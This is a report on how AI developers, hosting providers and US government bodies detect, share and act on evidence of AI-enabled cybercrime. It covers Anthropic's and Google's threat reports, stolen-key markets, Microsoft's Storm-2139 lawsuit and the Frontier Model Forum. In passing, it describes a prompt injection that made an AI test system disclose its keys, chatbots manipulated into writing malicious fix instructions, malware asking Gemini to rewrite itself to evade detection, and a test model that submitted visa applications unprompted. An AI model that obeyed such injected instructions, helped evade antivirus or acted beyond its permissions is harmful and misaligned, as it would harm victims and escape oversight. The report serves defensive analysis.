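GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several sets of criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. In one case, the criminals used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

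One French-speaking operator rented ten servers from Amazon's cloud business. The servers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Working credentials went straight to a Telegram group. Anthropic believes these credentials led to most of the confirmed breaches it associates with this operator.

The criminals also stole AI keys during their intrusions and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and to continue work on a shop for stolen payment cards. Using someone else's key gave them free computing power and made their requests appear to come from the key's owner. It also spread the evidence across three companies. Anthropic does not say who noticed the theft or what ended it, so any account of what each company could have seen is partly inference.

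The owner could have seen the key's usage and the bill for it. A small company might notice a sudden rise in usage or requests at three in the morning, but a large one might not. Another attacker in the report, a hacktivist who targeted European political parties, rotated between stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. An owner who notices the misuse can revoke the key at once without asking anyone, but will probably not know what the thief used it for without copies of the requests.

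Anthropic could see the requests and the addresses they came from. Requests made with the stolen key would have suddenly changed from those of an ordinary business application to instructions for an intrusion at a retailer. Work on the unfinished card shop could also connect the key to accounts where the same operator had worked on it before. But the account belonged to a victim, so the sensible first step was to contact the owner rather than ban the account. Anthropic says it engaged victims, authorities and industry partners in this case, but gives no dates.

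Amazon could see ten machines, the customer who paid for them and heavy traffic from app stores. That traffic is not obviously criminal, since companies that study app security also download apps in bulk. The operator had carelessly exposed the address of one server. With that address and the time of use from Anthropic, Amazon could have identified the customer and perhaps found the other nine machines. Anthropic does not say whether it told Amazon.

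A complaint to the host would have been too slow to stop the three-hour breach, since even the six-hour deadline that followed Spamhaus's reports in the Dutch case was twice as long. The servers that collected credentials were a better target for complaints, because those credentials enabled many later break-ins and the operator had to keep the servers running.

Anthropic's published indicators for GTG-50014 include the addresses the attackers connected from, the places they sent stolen data and the ID numbers of their Telegram groups. Some of the addresses were probably months old by September, and their hosts may have reassigned them. Anthropic lists the dating apps' server address with the month it saw the address in use, April 2026. A host can use that date to check the right customer's records, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to block the address today.

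### What 832 banned accounts can show

Individual cases cannot show which methods are common. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined this question in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All three work on such threats at Anthropic. They classified the activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that numbers attack techniques and groups them into tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data.

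Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers selected those with enough detail to classify, summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques. The telecoms company Verizon included some results from the first 11 months of data in its 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*.

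The most common use was preparation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 accounts, or 67.3%, used AI to write malware. Nearly 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to spread from one machine to others inside a network, known as lateral movement.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. They added these elements because multiplying them would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures concern, and a high score does not mean that an attack succeeded. Accounts with medium risk or higher made up 33% of the sample in the first six months and 56% in the second.

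The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). GTG-1002, the Chinese group from the November 2025 report, scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts had used more. GTG-1002 stood out because its software let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack and decide what to do next. ATT&CK has no entry for this, and Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE, which runs the catalogue.

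These results describe people whom Anthropic caught and could document well. They leave out attackers who successfully disguised their requests, used other companies' models, or ran their own. The selection may favour talkative customers and long sessions, since those leave more to classify. The study also omits the total number of accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, so readers cannot judge how unusual the 832 are.

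Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33% to 56%. The score draws on Anthropic's classifiers, so changes to them could affect both who entered the sample and how they scored. The researchers conclude that more attackers are using AI, but their evidence is a change in shares, which could happen even if the number of attackers fell. They also count each account as a separate actor. The September report describes one operator in Bangladesh who went through 29 accounts, and a few people like that could distort the percentages. The September cases are consistent with a shift towards work inside victims' networks, but the sample cannot establish how large that shift is among attackers generally.

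### Sharing behaviour in place of addresses and hashes

ATT&CK technique numbers make behaviour easier to share. Vectra AI's *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* describes how the security firm labels its detections with these numbers, so it can compare them directly with Anthropic's findings. Vectra reports strong coverage of the techniques that attackers use after breaking in, but it sells that coverage, so the claim needs some caution. The firm also concedes that its customers cannot see the early stages of an attack, where attackers use AI most heavily.

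For the later stages of an attack, a technique's number is only a starting point. One of the techniques that Anthropic associates with high risk is the use of valid accounts, which means logging in with real credentials, as employees do every day. To tell attackers from employees, a security firm needs to know which kind of account the attackers prefer, where they log in from and what they do in the next ten minutes. The description of GTG-20006's sign-in trick supplies that sort of detail, which is more useful to a defender than the technique's number.

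Another case in the September report allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of indicator. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated test system would process, and the system disclosed the keys it held. The attacker then tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, using the same infrastructure. If the first victim had shared an address from that infrastructure within hours, the other companies could have blocked it immediately. A description of the method would have taken longer to use, since each company would have had to check its own test systems. But it would have remained useful after the attacker changed servers, and it would have helped companies the attacker had not yet targeted.

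Behavioural patterns can therefore do much of what hashes do, at least for organisations that keep good records and employ people to study them. Smaller organisations rely on products that automatically block known files and addresses, so an up-to-date list of these is still more practical for them. Attackers also make mistakes that automation does not correct. The French-speaking operator who ran ten servers efficiently also exposed several of his Telegram bots' access tokens and registered a domain that imitated the French police.

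Patterns are a much weaker substitute when the aim is a takedown, because a hosting provider needs to know which machine to look at and when. It cannot suspend "valid accounts" or an automated rebuilding loop. A pattern could help it search for related machines once it has one machine's address, or pick out customers worth a closer look. GTG-20006, for instance, repeatedly registered domains, set up servers, used them briefly to deliver files and abandoned them. A host could search its records for customers who do the same, but software developers also routinely create and discard servers, and Anthropic gives no estimate of how many developers such a search would flag.

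## Google and Microsoft: developers that also run clouds and security teams

Google and Microsoft each serve AI models, rent out servers and employ people who investigate break-ins. A hosting provider that receives a behavioural pattern still has to find the customer it describes, but these two companies can sometimes skip that step. If a suspicious chat mentions a server in the company's own cloud, its staff can look up who pays for the server, check its activity and switch it off without persuading another company's abuse team to act.

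In the invented case, the server belonged to a reseller's customer and stayed online for two days after the complaint. If the attacker had rented it from the developer, investigators could have compared the chat with the billing record and looked for other machines paid for with the same card. This works only if the attacker uses one company for both the chat and the server. Privacy law and customer contracts may also limit what one department can look up for another.

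### Inside Google's AI Threat Tracker

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and propagandists for the whole company, publishes its findings in a series of reports. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) appeared that November, and further editions followed in February, May, September and November 2026. The May edition draws on Gemini, the group's own research and the casework of Mandiant, a security firm that Google bought in 2022. According to CyberInsider, the September edition draws on Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of known groups and activity that Google's platform defences detected.

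With these sources, Google can sometimes match a Gemini request to an attack. A group it calls UNC6418, which it has not linked to any country, used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC6418 target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Google does not say whether it warned the targets before the emails arrived.

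The Iranian state group TEMP.Zagros, also known as MuddyWater, gave Google a more direct lead. The group asked Gemini for help with a script that received encrypted commands and ran them. The script contained the encryption key and the domain of the group's control server. According to the November 2025 edition, this mistake helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. Google does not say how it did this. It may have suspended a server, blocked the domain in its own products or alerted another company.

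In most cases Google reports only that it took action "by disabling the assets associated with this activity", which could mean accounts, keys, cloud projects or servers. Google is more precise about Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit whose sellers advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts it identified and the related projects in AI Studio, its service for programmers. Only the other suppliers could close Xanthorox's accounts with them, and Google does not say whether it contacted them.

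Google's security work also finds misuse that would not appear in Gemini's records. The May 2026 edition describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular server administration tool. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google is highly confident that the criminals used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, though it does not think the model was Gemini. The attack code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw and believes this may have prevented the attack.

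Google also runs services that can keep attackers from reaching victims. In a campaign that Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw in December 2025, attackers got chatbots to write instructions for fixing a common computer problem, with a malicious command presented as the solution. They then used the chatbots' public sharing feature to turn the conversation into a web page and bought ads that led to it. People who followed the instructions installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers used ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, so the AI developers were hosting the harmful pages. Google's analysts worked with its advertising business and with Safe Browsing, its service that warns people about dangerous websites, to block the pages and restrict their promotion. A developer without those businesses would have had to ask another company to do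 both.

### Malware that calls Gemini while it runs

In early June 2025 Google found an experimental Windows program that it named PROMPTFLUX. The program opens a decoy installer to hide its activity and has a module called "Thinking Robot", designed to query Gemini periodically for code that antivirus software will not recognise. The prompt specifies that Gemini should return only code, so that the program can use the output directly. One version, described in the November 2025 edition, prompts Gemini to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour.

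A hash of such a file would be out of date within an hour. But each new version must contain the program's Gemini API key to request the next rewrite, so the prompt instructs Gemini to keep the key in the code. This makes the key a much better indicator than the hash. An antivirus company can search files for it, and Google can revoke it, which stops every copy that relies on it from rewriting itself. Google's records for the key, which other companies do not have, should also show which internet addresses the calls came from, and therefore roughly where the infected machines are.

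Revoking the key does not remove the malware, so defenders elsewhere still have to find infected machines. They can look for calls to Gemini, but encryption normally hides the prompt, and the malware contacts the same Google service as legitimate software. In an office where people use Gemini all day, a call to that service is weak evidence of infection. A call is more suspicious if it comes from a machine that has no reason to use AI, or from a script that started by itself at login. An administrator can search for such calls without knowing the attacker's key.

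PROMPTFLUX was still experimental. Its author had switched off the self-rewriting function, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Google disabled the associated assets and used what it had learned to make Gemini better at refusing such requests.

A second program, HONESTCUE, shows why a developer may need a copy of the malware to recognise its requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group found it in September 2025. It prompts Gemini to write a short program that downloads and runs a file, then compiles the code in memory, so this stage leaves no file on disk for antivirus software to scan. Many ordinary installers also download and run files, and Google acknowledges that a prompt like this is unlikely to look malicious by itself. One of the prompts was for a program that prints a greeting.

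Once analysts have a sample, however, they know the exact wording of the prompts. A company that also serves the model can search its records for that wording, find the accounts that sent it and see their other prompts. Google does not say that it did this with HONESTCUE. A security firm with the same sample would have had to send the prompts to Google and rely on it to run the search.

Some attackers have already prepared for revoked keys. PROMPTSPY, Android spyware that the security firm ESET first identified, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that its operators can send a new Gemini key to infected phones without reinstalling the program, so revoking one key interrupts the spyware only until they supply another. Google could also act on the phones themselves, because Play Protect,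 a security service that is on by default on Android devices with Google's software, blocks known versions of PROMPTSPY. Revoking keys does not stop malware that uses an open-weight model on a machine the attacker controls.

### The trade in stolen model access

Attackers who replace their keys need a steady supply of new ones, which they can get from a growing market. The average price of a stolen AI account more than doubled in 2026, according to the September edition, as reported in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). Buyers want Gemini, Claude, and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Some password-stealing programs now also look for coding assistants' settings files, which may contain API keys in plain text. Google links the price rise to growing demand. Faster bans could also have raised prices by making working accounts scarcer, and the average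 price alone is not enough to distinguish the two effects.

Stolen access sells for well below the retail price. Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* mentions an earlier campaign that resold it at a discount of 40% to 60%. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, told the Financial Times that discounts reach 97%, according to *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, an account of the interview by 龙 on a Chinese news site. That would bring a $200 monthly subscription down to $6. Some sellers also promise a replacement if the developer bans the account. A ban therefore interrupts their customers only briefly, and other developers can learn little from a list of banned accounts about which account a customer will use next.

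On 2 November 2026 Google and Mandiant published a separate report on this kind of theft, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). The victims pay the fraudulent charges, which exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). Mandiant responded to these cases, so they probably overstate the typical loss. They involved several cloud and model providers (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*), so Mandiant can see some thefts outside Google's own cloud, but only at organisations that call it in.

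The criminals have begun to specialise, with some stealing access and others running what Google calls "LLM mixers", gateways that pool stolen access and resell it. The May edition describes a Chinese group, UNC5673, that used a publicly available relay program to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. A developer that examines one account in such a pool may find several people's work mixed together and miss whatever the gateway sent to competing developers. Google suggests that developers look for network traces of the gateways. A hosting provider that closed a gateway could cut off many users at once, at least until the operator moved it elsewhere.

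In April 2026 an intruder went further and set up AI services inside a victim's cloud account. According to Mitchell, the intruder got in with an exposed GitHub access token, then switched on the cloud's enterprise AI services, installed tools for accessing models, rented computing power and requested a larger allowance of graphics processors. The tools ran in containers, which are packaged programs isolated from the rest of a system. Lojo (2026), in *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk*, points out that companies managing clouds for others could notice unusual containers, requests for larger allowances and rising costs before the customer does.

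The request for more processors is probably the most useful of these signs, because it goes to the cloud provider, which can hold it until the account's owner confirms it through a separate channel. An AI developer without a cloud business would not see the request. Rising costs are more ambiguous. Hultquist said in the interview that a company that has just installed AI systems expects its computing use to jump.

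Another intrusion shows how little time there may be to act. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud and combined a coding chatbot with written instructions for agents. In under six hours, the agents planned and ran a campaign that stole thousands of credentials from other parties, fixing their own errors and changing internet addresses as they went. The traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so blocking them would have blocked the victim too. The cloud provider might have caught the campaign in progress, since it could see what the machines were doing.

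In the September edition, Google said it had not seen attackers run a fully autonomous operation against real targets, from finding an unknown flaw to exploiting it. By mid-November, it was reporting that an AI framework had turned flaws into working attacks on its own in real intrusions, according to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026).

CyberInsider reports that Google found an exposed control server for an agent-run system called Recon. Its dashboard could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. Many companies could act on such a list at once, because each can cancel the credentials it issued, but somebody has to send each company its part of the list.

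### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft filed a complaint in a federal court in Virginia over stolen access to OpenAI's models, which it sells through its cloud business, Azure. Microsoft had noticed in July 2024 that someone was using customers' API keys to make images that broke its rules. According to the complaint, a group had stolen the keys from paying customers, though Microsoft did not know exactly how. The group offered a program called de3u, which let people make images with OpenAI's DALL-E without writing code, and a relay that passed their requests to Azure using the stolen keys.

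Microsoft cut off the group's access and strengthened its own safeguards without needing a court order. But the group could still have used its website and relay with newly stolen keys, and Microsoft did not control the website's domain. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people under laws including the main American statute against computer fraud, and the court allowed it to seize aitism.net, a domain central to the operation. When the case became public in January 2025, Microsoft said the seizure would help it gather evidence about the people responsible, learn how they made money and disrupt other infrastructure.

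In February 2025 Microsoft amended the complaint to name four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It called the network Storm-2139 and divided its members into those who created the tools, those who adapted and supplied them, and those who used them. Some users made fake sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

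Microsoft reported that, after the seizure, people in the group's channels speculated about who would be identified and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Some suspected members emailed those lawyers to blame others. A quiet account ban probably would not have provoked this reaction. These accounts come from the plaintiff, but they suggest that the lawsuit unsettled the group and produced new leads. They do not show that the theft of model access declined, and by 2026 Google was describing a larger and more organised trade.

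### A court order compared with a notice

The Storm-2139 case shows when even an AI developer with its own cloud and security team needs outside help. It can revoke its own keys immediately, but it needs cooperation or a court order to act against a domain or server that belongs to someone else. The table compares these options, with speeds estimated from the cases described so far and from ordinary court procedure.

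| | Action within one company | Voluntary notice | Court-ordered seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to days | Hours to weeks, or never | Often days once a company files, after weeks or months of preparation |
| Proof required | A breach of the company's own terms | Whatever convinces the recipient | Sworn evidence of a probable legal violation and urgent harm |
| Reach abroad | Wherever the company has customers | Any country, but the recipient can usually ignore it | Companies within the court's power, even if the attackers live elsewhere |

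About five months passed between Microsoft's discovery of the misuse and its lawsuit. Presumably much of that time went into tracing the group, so a faster court would not have shortened it much. A US federal court will issue an emergency order without first alerting the other side only if the company shows that it will probably win and that waiting would cause immediate, irreparable harm. A company can notify a host without going to a judge, but the host may forward the notice to the customer, who then has time to move. Going to court has the advantage of secrecy, and Microsoft's complaint stayed sealed until January.

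A seizure can also work against attackers abroad. Verisign, based in Virginia, runs the central registry for .net domains, so an American court can have such a domain redirected even if its owner lives in Iran and its server is in Vietnam. Visitors then reach a machine that the plaintiff controls, which can provide evidence about who was using the site. The court would have much less power over a domain ending in another country's code, or over a foreign hosting company that does no business in the United States. A notice can go to any of them, but a company can easily disregard it, as the Dutch host's records show.

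Court orders therefore suit infrastructure that a group needs for months and cannot easily replace, such as a well-known website where it sells access. They are useless against a campaign that ends within six hours. They also require lawyers, investigators and enough evidence to satisfy a judge. Microsoft has a permanent department for this work, its Digital Crimes Unit, but a small host or a new AI company would usually have to rely on notices.

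### What reaches smaller hosts

A small hosting company receives much less information than an investigator inside Google can see. Registered users can get a free collection of indicators of compromise with the February 2026 edition, and a host could compare the addresses in it with its own servers in a few minutes. The May edition has tables that match attackers' methods to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks involving AI systems. These tables help a security team write detection rules but do not identify specific machines. Google also sells threat intelligence and publishes general advice. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) covers threats to all cloud providers, but it is written for decision-makers rather than abuse desks.

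Some published details would be useful to a host of any size. In November 2025 Google found COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and was apparently built with Lovable, a service that creates web applications from written requests. Its makers left long diagnostic messages in the code, all with the same prefix, including one that recorded each password attempt. Google Threat Intelligence Group published examples and called them a unique fingerprint. The attackers had hidden their servers' addresses behind Cloudflare, which relays web traffic, so the messages were a better lead than an address. A host could search for them in its customers' public pages without learning anything about the attacker's chats.

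However, Google can take months to publish what it finds. It found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025 and described it in November, and it also published its findings on HONESTCUE about five months after discovering it. Google may have warned selected companies sooner, but the three editions from November 2025 to May 2026 do not mention notifying any outside hosting provider. The May edition does describe contact with the maker of the vulnerable administration tool.

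A small host that finds one of its addresses in Google's collection must also work out whether the customer is a criminal or a victim, whereas Google can compare a chat with payment records and server activity. Attackers who expect Google to check Gemini accounts against its own cloud can avoid that check by planning with Gemini and renting the server from a company that has never seen the chat.

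## The Frontier Model Forum exchange and the planned US government centre

When an attacker divides work among several developers' models, each developer holds only part of the evidence. Six developers can exchange evidence through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In July 2025, the US government announced plans for its own sharing centre.

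### What the six developers agreed to share

All the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and members can share information about suspected attackers, their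 methods and technical indicators. Capabilities of concern are model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and "model autonomy". The Forum does not define "model autonomy", which usually means a model's ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human direction.

Only members receive the information, and they may use it for nine listed safety or security purposes, such as improving threat detection, testing models and planning for incidents. This restriction protects a company that admits a weakness, because rivals are not allowed to use the admission to improve their own products. It also lowers the antitrust risk. Competitors could use information about each other's customers or products to fix prices or divide up a market, and regulators have less reason to suspect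 this when the rules limit the exchange to safety. The Forum says it built legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but describes them only in general terms.

Three of the six members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also run large cloud services, so an indicator Anthropic sends through the Forum could reach the company that rents out the attacker's server. It is less clear whether that company could pass the indicator to the team that handles abuse of its cloud. One of the nine permitted purposes is improving systems that detect "potential misuse", which might cover suspending a server. However, the Forum describes all nine as ways of making frontier AI safer and does not mention cloud customers. Hosting providers that do not build advanced models of their own receive nothing through the Forum.

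### The first year's results

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance on requests that could help either a researcher or an attacker, such as some questions about viruses or software flaws, and to build datasets for testing how models answer such requests.

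The Forum's examples mostly concern making models harder to misuse. A shared jailbreak is useful because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's model, and the recipient can test it the same day. The Forum gives no example of a member closing an account or a host removing a server because of a shared indicator, and no figures for how much members shared or how quickly. Its statement that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" is plausible, but it comes from the organisation that runs the exchange.

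The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. In May it was still working on this and exploring exchanges with governments. Expansion matters because an attacker banned by all six members can move to a developer that never received the warning. The six did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. But each new participant makes leaks more likely, and members have to trust another competitor with information about their weaknesses.

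### Where ordinary misuse fits

The definition of a threat concerns attacks on models. A fraudster who asks a chatbot to write a parcel scam is using the model's normal functions rather than attacking it, and the victims are the people who receive the scam on their phones. The table applies the categories in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* to the kinds of event described so far. The judgements in the last column are inferences from its wording.

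| Event | Closest category | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on several models | Vulnerabilities | Clearly |
| A gang that resells stolen API keys | Threats | Clearly, as unauthorised access |
| Mass copying of a model's answers | Threats | Fairly well; three members have chosen to use the Forum for it |
| A test in which a model breaks into computers unaided | Capabilities of concern | Clearly, as a finding about the model |
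| Spies who use agents to rebuild malware | Threats or capabilities | Partly; the agreement aims at advanced cyber threats, but the spies' targets are governments |
| A romance scam written with a chatbot | None | Poorly |
| The address of a rented server from which an agent is attacking others | None | Poorly, unless the attack is on a model |

In practice, members may also share information outside the agreement's listed categories. By March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum had helped notify researchers at other member companies about the contents of OpenAI's threat reports, which mostly concern scams, propaganda and hacking. Developers can also contact each other directly, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about banned users who had returned, so an employee who wants to warn a competitor about a scammer can probably do so. But the agreement gives members rules and legal cover only for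 the listed categories, and a cautious lawyer may advise against sharing anything else.

The Forum's model autonomy category concerns what a model is able to do, so including it does not mean that the Forum already handles runaway agents. A member could report that its new model copies itself to other machines during tests, and its competitors could then test their own models for the same behaviour. Such a report would help them prepare, but it would not alert a hosting provider that an agent had just rented one of its servers.

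### A common interest in stopping copies

The Forum's members found it easier to cooperate against companies that copied their models. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would share information about such copying through the Forum, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

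In this method, called distillation, the copier sends many questions to a capable "teacher" model, records the answers and trains a cheaper "student" model to produce similar ones. The copier can collect the answers through ordinary accounts, without breaking into anything. The technique is legitimate in itself, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The companies object when a competitor uses it on their models without permission. OpenAI and Microsoft accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026.

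The signs that the three companies exchange can probably be inferred from how distillation works, though FDD does not list them. A copier needs a huge number of answers, so it would spread its questions over many accounts to stay below each one's limits. Those accounts may share payment details, internet addresses or a pattern of sign-up times. The copier would work through a subject methodically, perhaps asking for the model's reasoning each time, and would seldom follow up on an answer as a curious person does. If OpenAI found 300 such accounts sending similar questions in the same order, it could give Anthropic the payment details and a description of the sequence, and Anthropic could search for both. The payment details would be more precise, but the sequence would still be useful if the copier changed cards. However, the sequence might also match a university team testing several models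 with the same questions.

American developers have a clear commercial motive, because many leading Chinese models are cheaper than theirs or free to run, and a successful copy can take the original's customers. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports that US officials have estimated the cost to American developers at billions of dollars in annual profits. This is a rough estimate of sales that never took place, from a government that wants to restrain Chinese AI. Roya News also reports that OpenAI confirmed its participation and pointed to a memo in which it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work.

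Developers have more incentive to share information about copying than about fraud. If OpenAI bans a scammer who then moves to Gemini, OpenAI has lost a bad customer and the harm falls on the scammer's victims. But a copier who moves to Gemini after being blocked can still build a cheap model that competes with ChatGPT, so OpenAI benefits when Google's defences improve. Reporting a copier is also less embarrassing than admitting that a model helped someone steal passwords, because the developer appears as the victim.

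This makes the April decision weak evidence that competitors will share as readily when strangers bear the harm. The decision does show that rivalry alone does not prevent sharing. The same three companies were planning a joint standards body that they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. People who already exchange lists of suspicious accounts every week could fairly easily add a fraudster to the list if their lawyers agreed.

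### The government centre proposed in 2025

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI strategy that included a plan for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. ISACs are membership organisations through which companies in one industry exchange warnings about attacks. Banks, hospitals and water companies have long had them. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the new one, and AI developers, other companies and government agencies would use it to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and incidents involving AI systems.

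The planned US government centre would have a wider remit than the Forum's, because companies that do not build models could take part and incident reports could cover harm that has already happened. In principle, a developer could alert power companies, software makers and cloud providers with a single warning.

Six months later the centre was still under discussion. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said on 3 February 2026 that he knew of no timeline for launching it. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes him calling the plan "a pre-decisional memo". Officials were weighing several options and did not want to duplicate what companies already had. In April FDD was still urging the administration to speed up.

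The IT-ISAC, the existing ISAC for information technology companies, had argued against the plan from the start. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody set up separate centres for phishing or custom malware. An ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. The IT-ISAC says it already discusses AI threats with its members and has forums dedicated to the subject. ISACs in other industries can adapt a warning to their own members' equipment. The government can already use these channels to share any intelligence it has about AI threats.

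The IT-ISAC has an interest in this argument, since a new centre might compete with it for members and government attention. The argument is still strong for the misuse described in the developers' threat reports. A bank that is warned about a malicious domain can block it whether a person or a chatbot wrote the phishing email, and its staff do not need another mailing list to monitor. The argument is weaker for attacks on models themselves, which few companies outside the AI industry know how to investigate. It also depends on there being a "threat actor" who uses AI as a tool, but an agent may enter a system that its operator never meant it to touch.

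The government also already has a machine-readable channel, the Automated Indicator Sharing programme. Participants sign an agreement and connect a server, which then receives indicators automatically. Most of the indicators come from government agencies, but companies can submit their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). A small hosting provider could join and check the addresses it receives against its own network. The programme counts malicious websites, activity by known attackers and newly identified techniques as indicators, so an AI developer's findings would often qualify.

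### The groups set up in 2026

While the AI-ISAC was still only planned, the White House created two other bodies. The first is a group that the administration set up in July 2026, following an executive order that President Trump issued in June. In it, AI developers and providers of essential services share the software vulnerabilities that advanced models discover, and avoid repeating each other's work. According to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the group includes developers of open-source models, though the White House cyber director did not name them.

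The group handles flaws that somebody could exploit rather than traces of a person or agent exploiting them. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's scheduling software, the group can help the hospital fix it before an attack. That may prevent more harm than any list of addresses. But a hosting provider would not learn from the group which customer is scanning hospitals for the same flaw.

In October Trump formed a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The announcement came days after AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task*, 2026). On 15 October the task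 force adopted its charter and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology.

The task force plans to have developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks through a reporting system that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, so they were considering the behaviour of models as well as customers' crimes. But no new laws or rules were discussed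 at the first meeting.

When the task force met again on 12 November, members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The task force adopted none of these possible approaches, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

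CISA, which was to house the AI-ISAC's work, has no visible part in the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say CISA's absence could make it harder for the task force to work with companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA has spent years building contacts with those companies. An intelligence director and a Pentagon official may be good at getting developers to report, but someone still has to pass each warning to a water company or a web host in a form it can use. It is unclear whether the task force will replace the AI-ISAC, absorb it or leave it to CISA.

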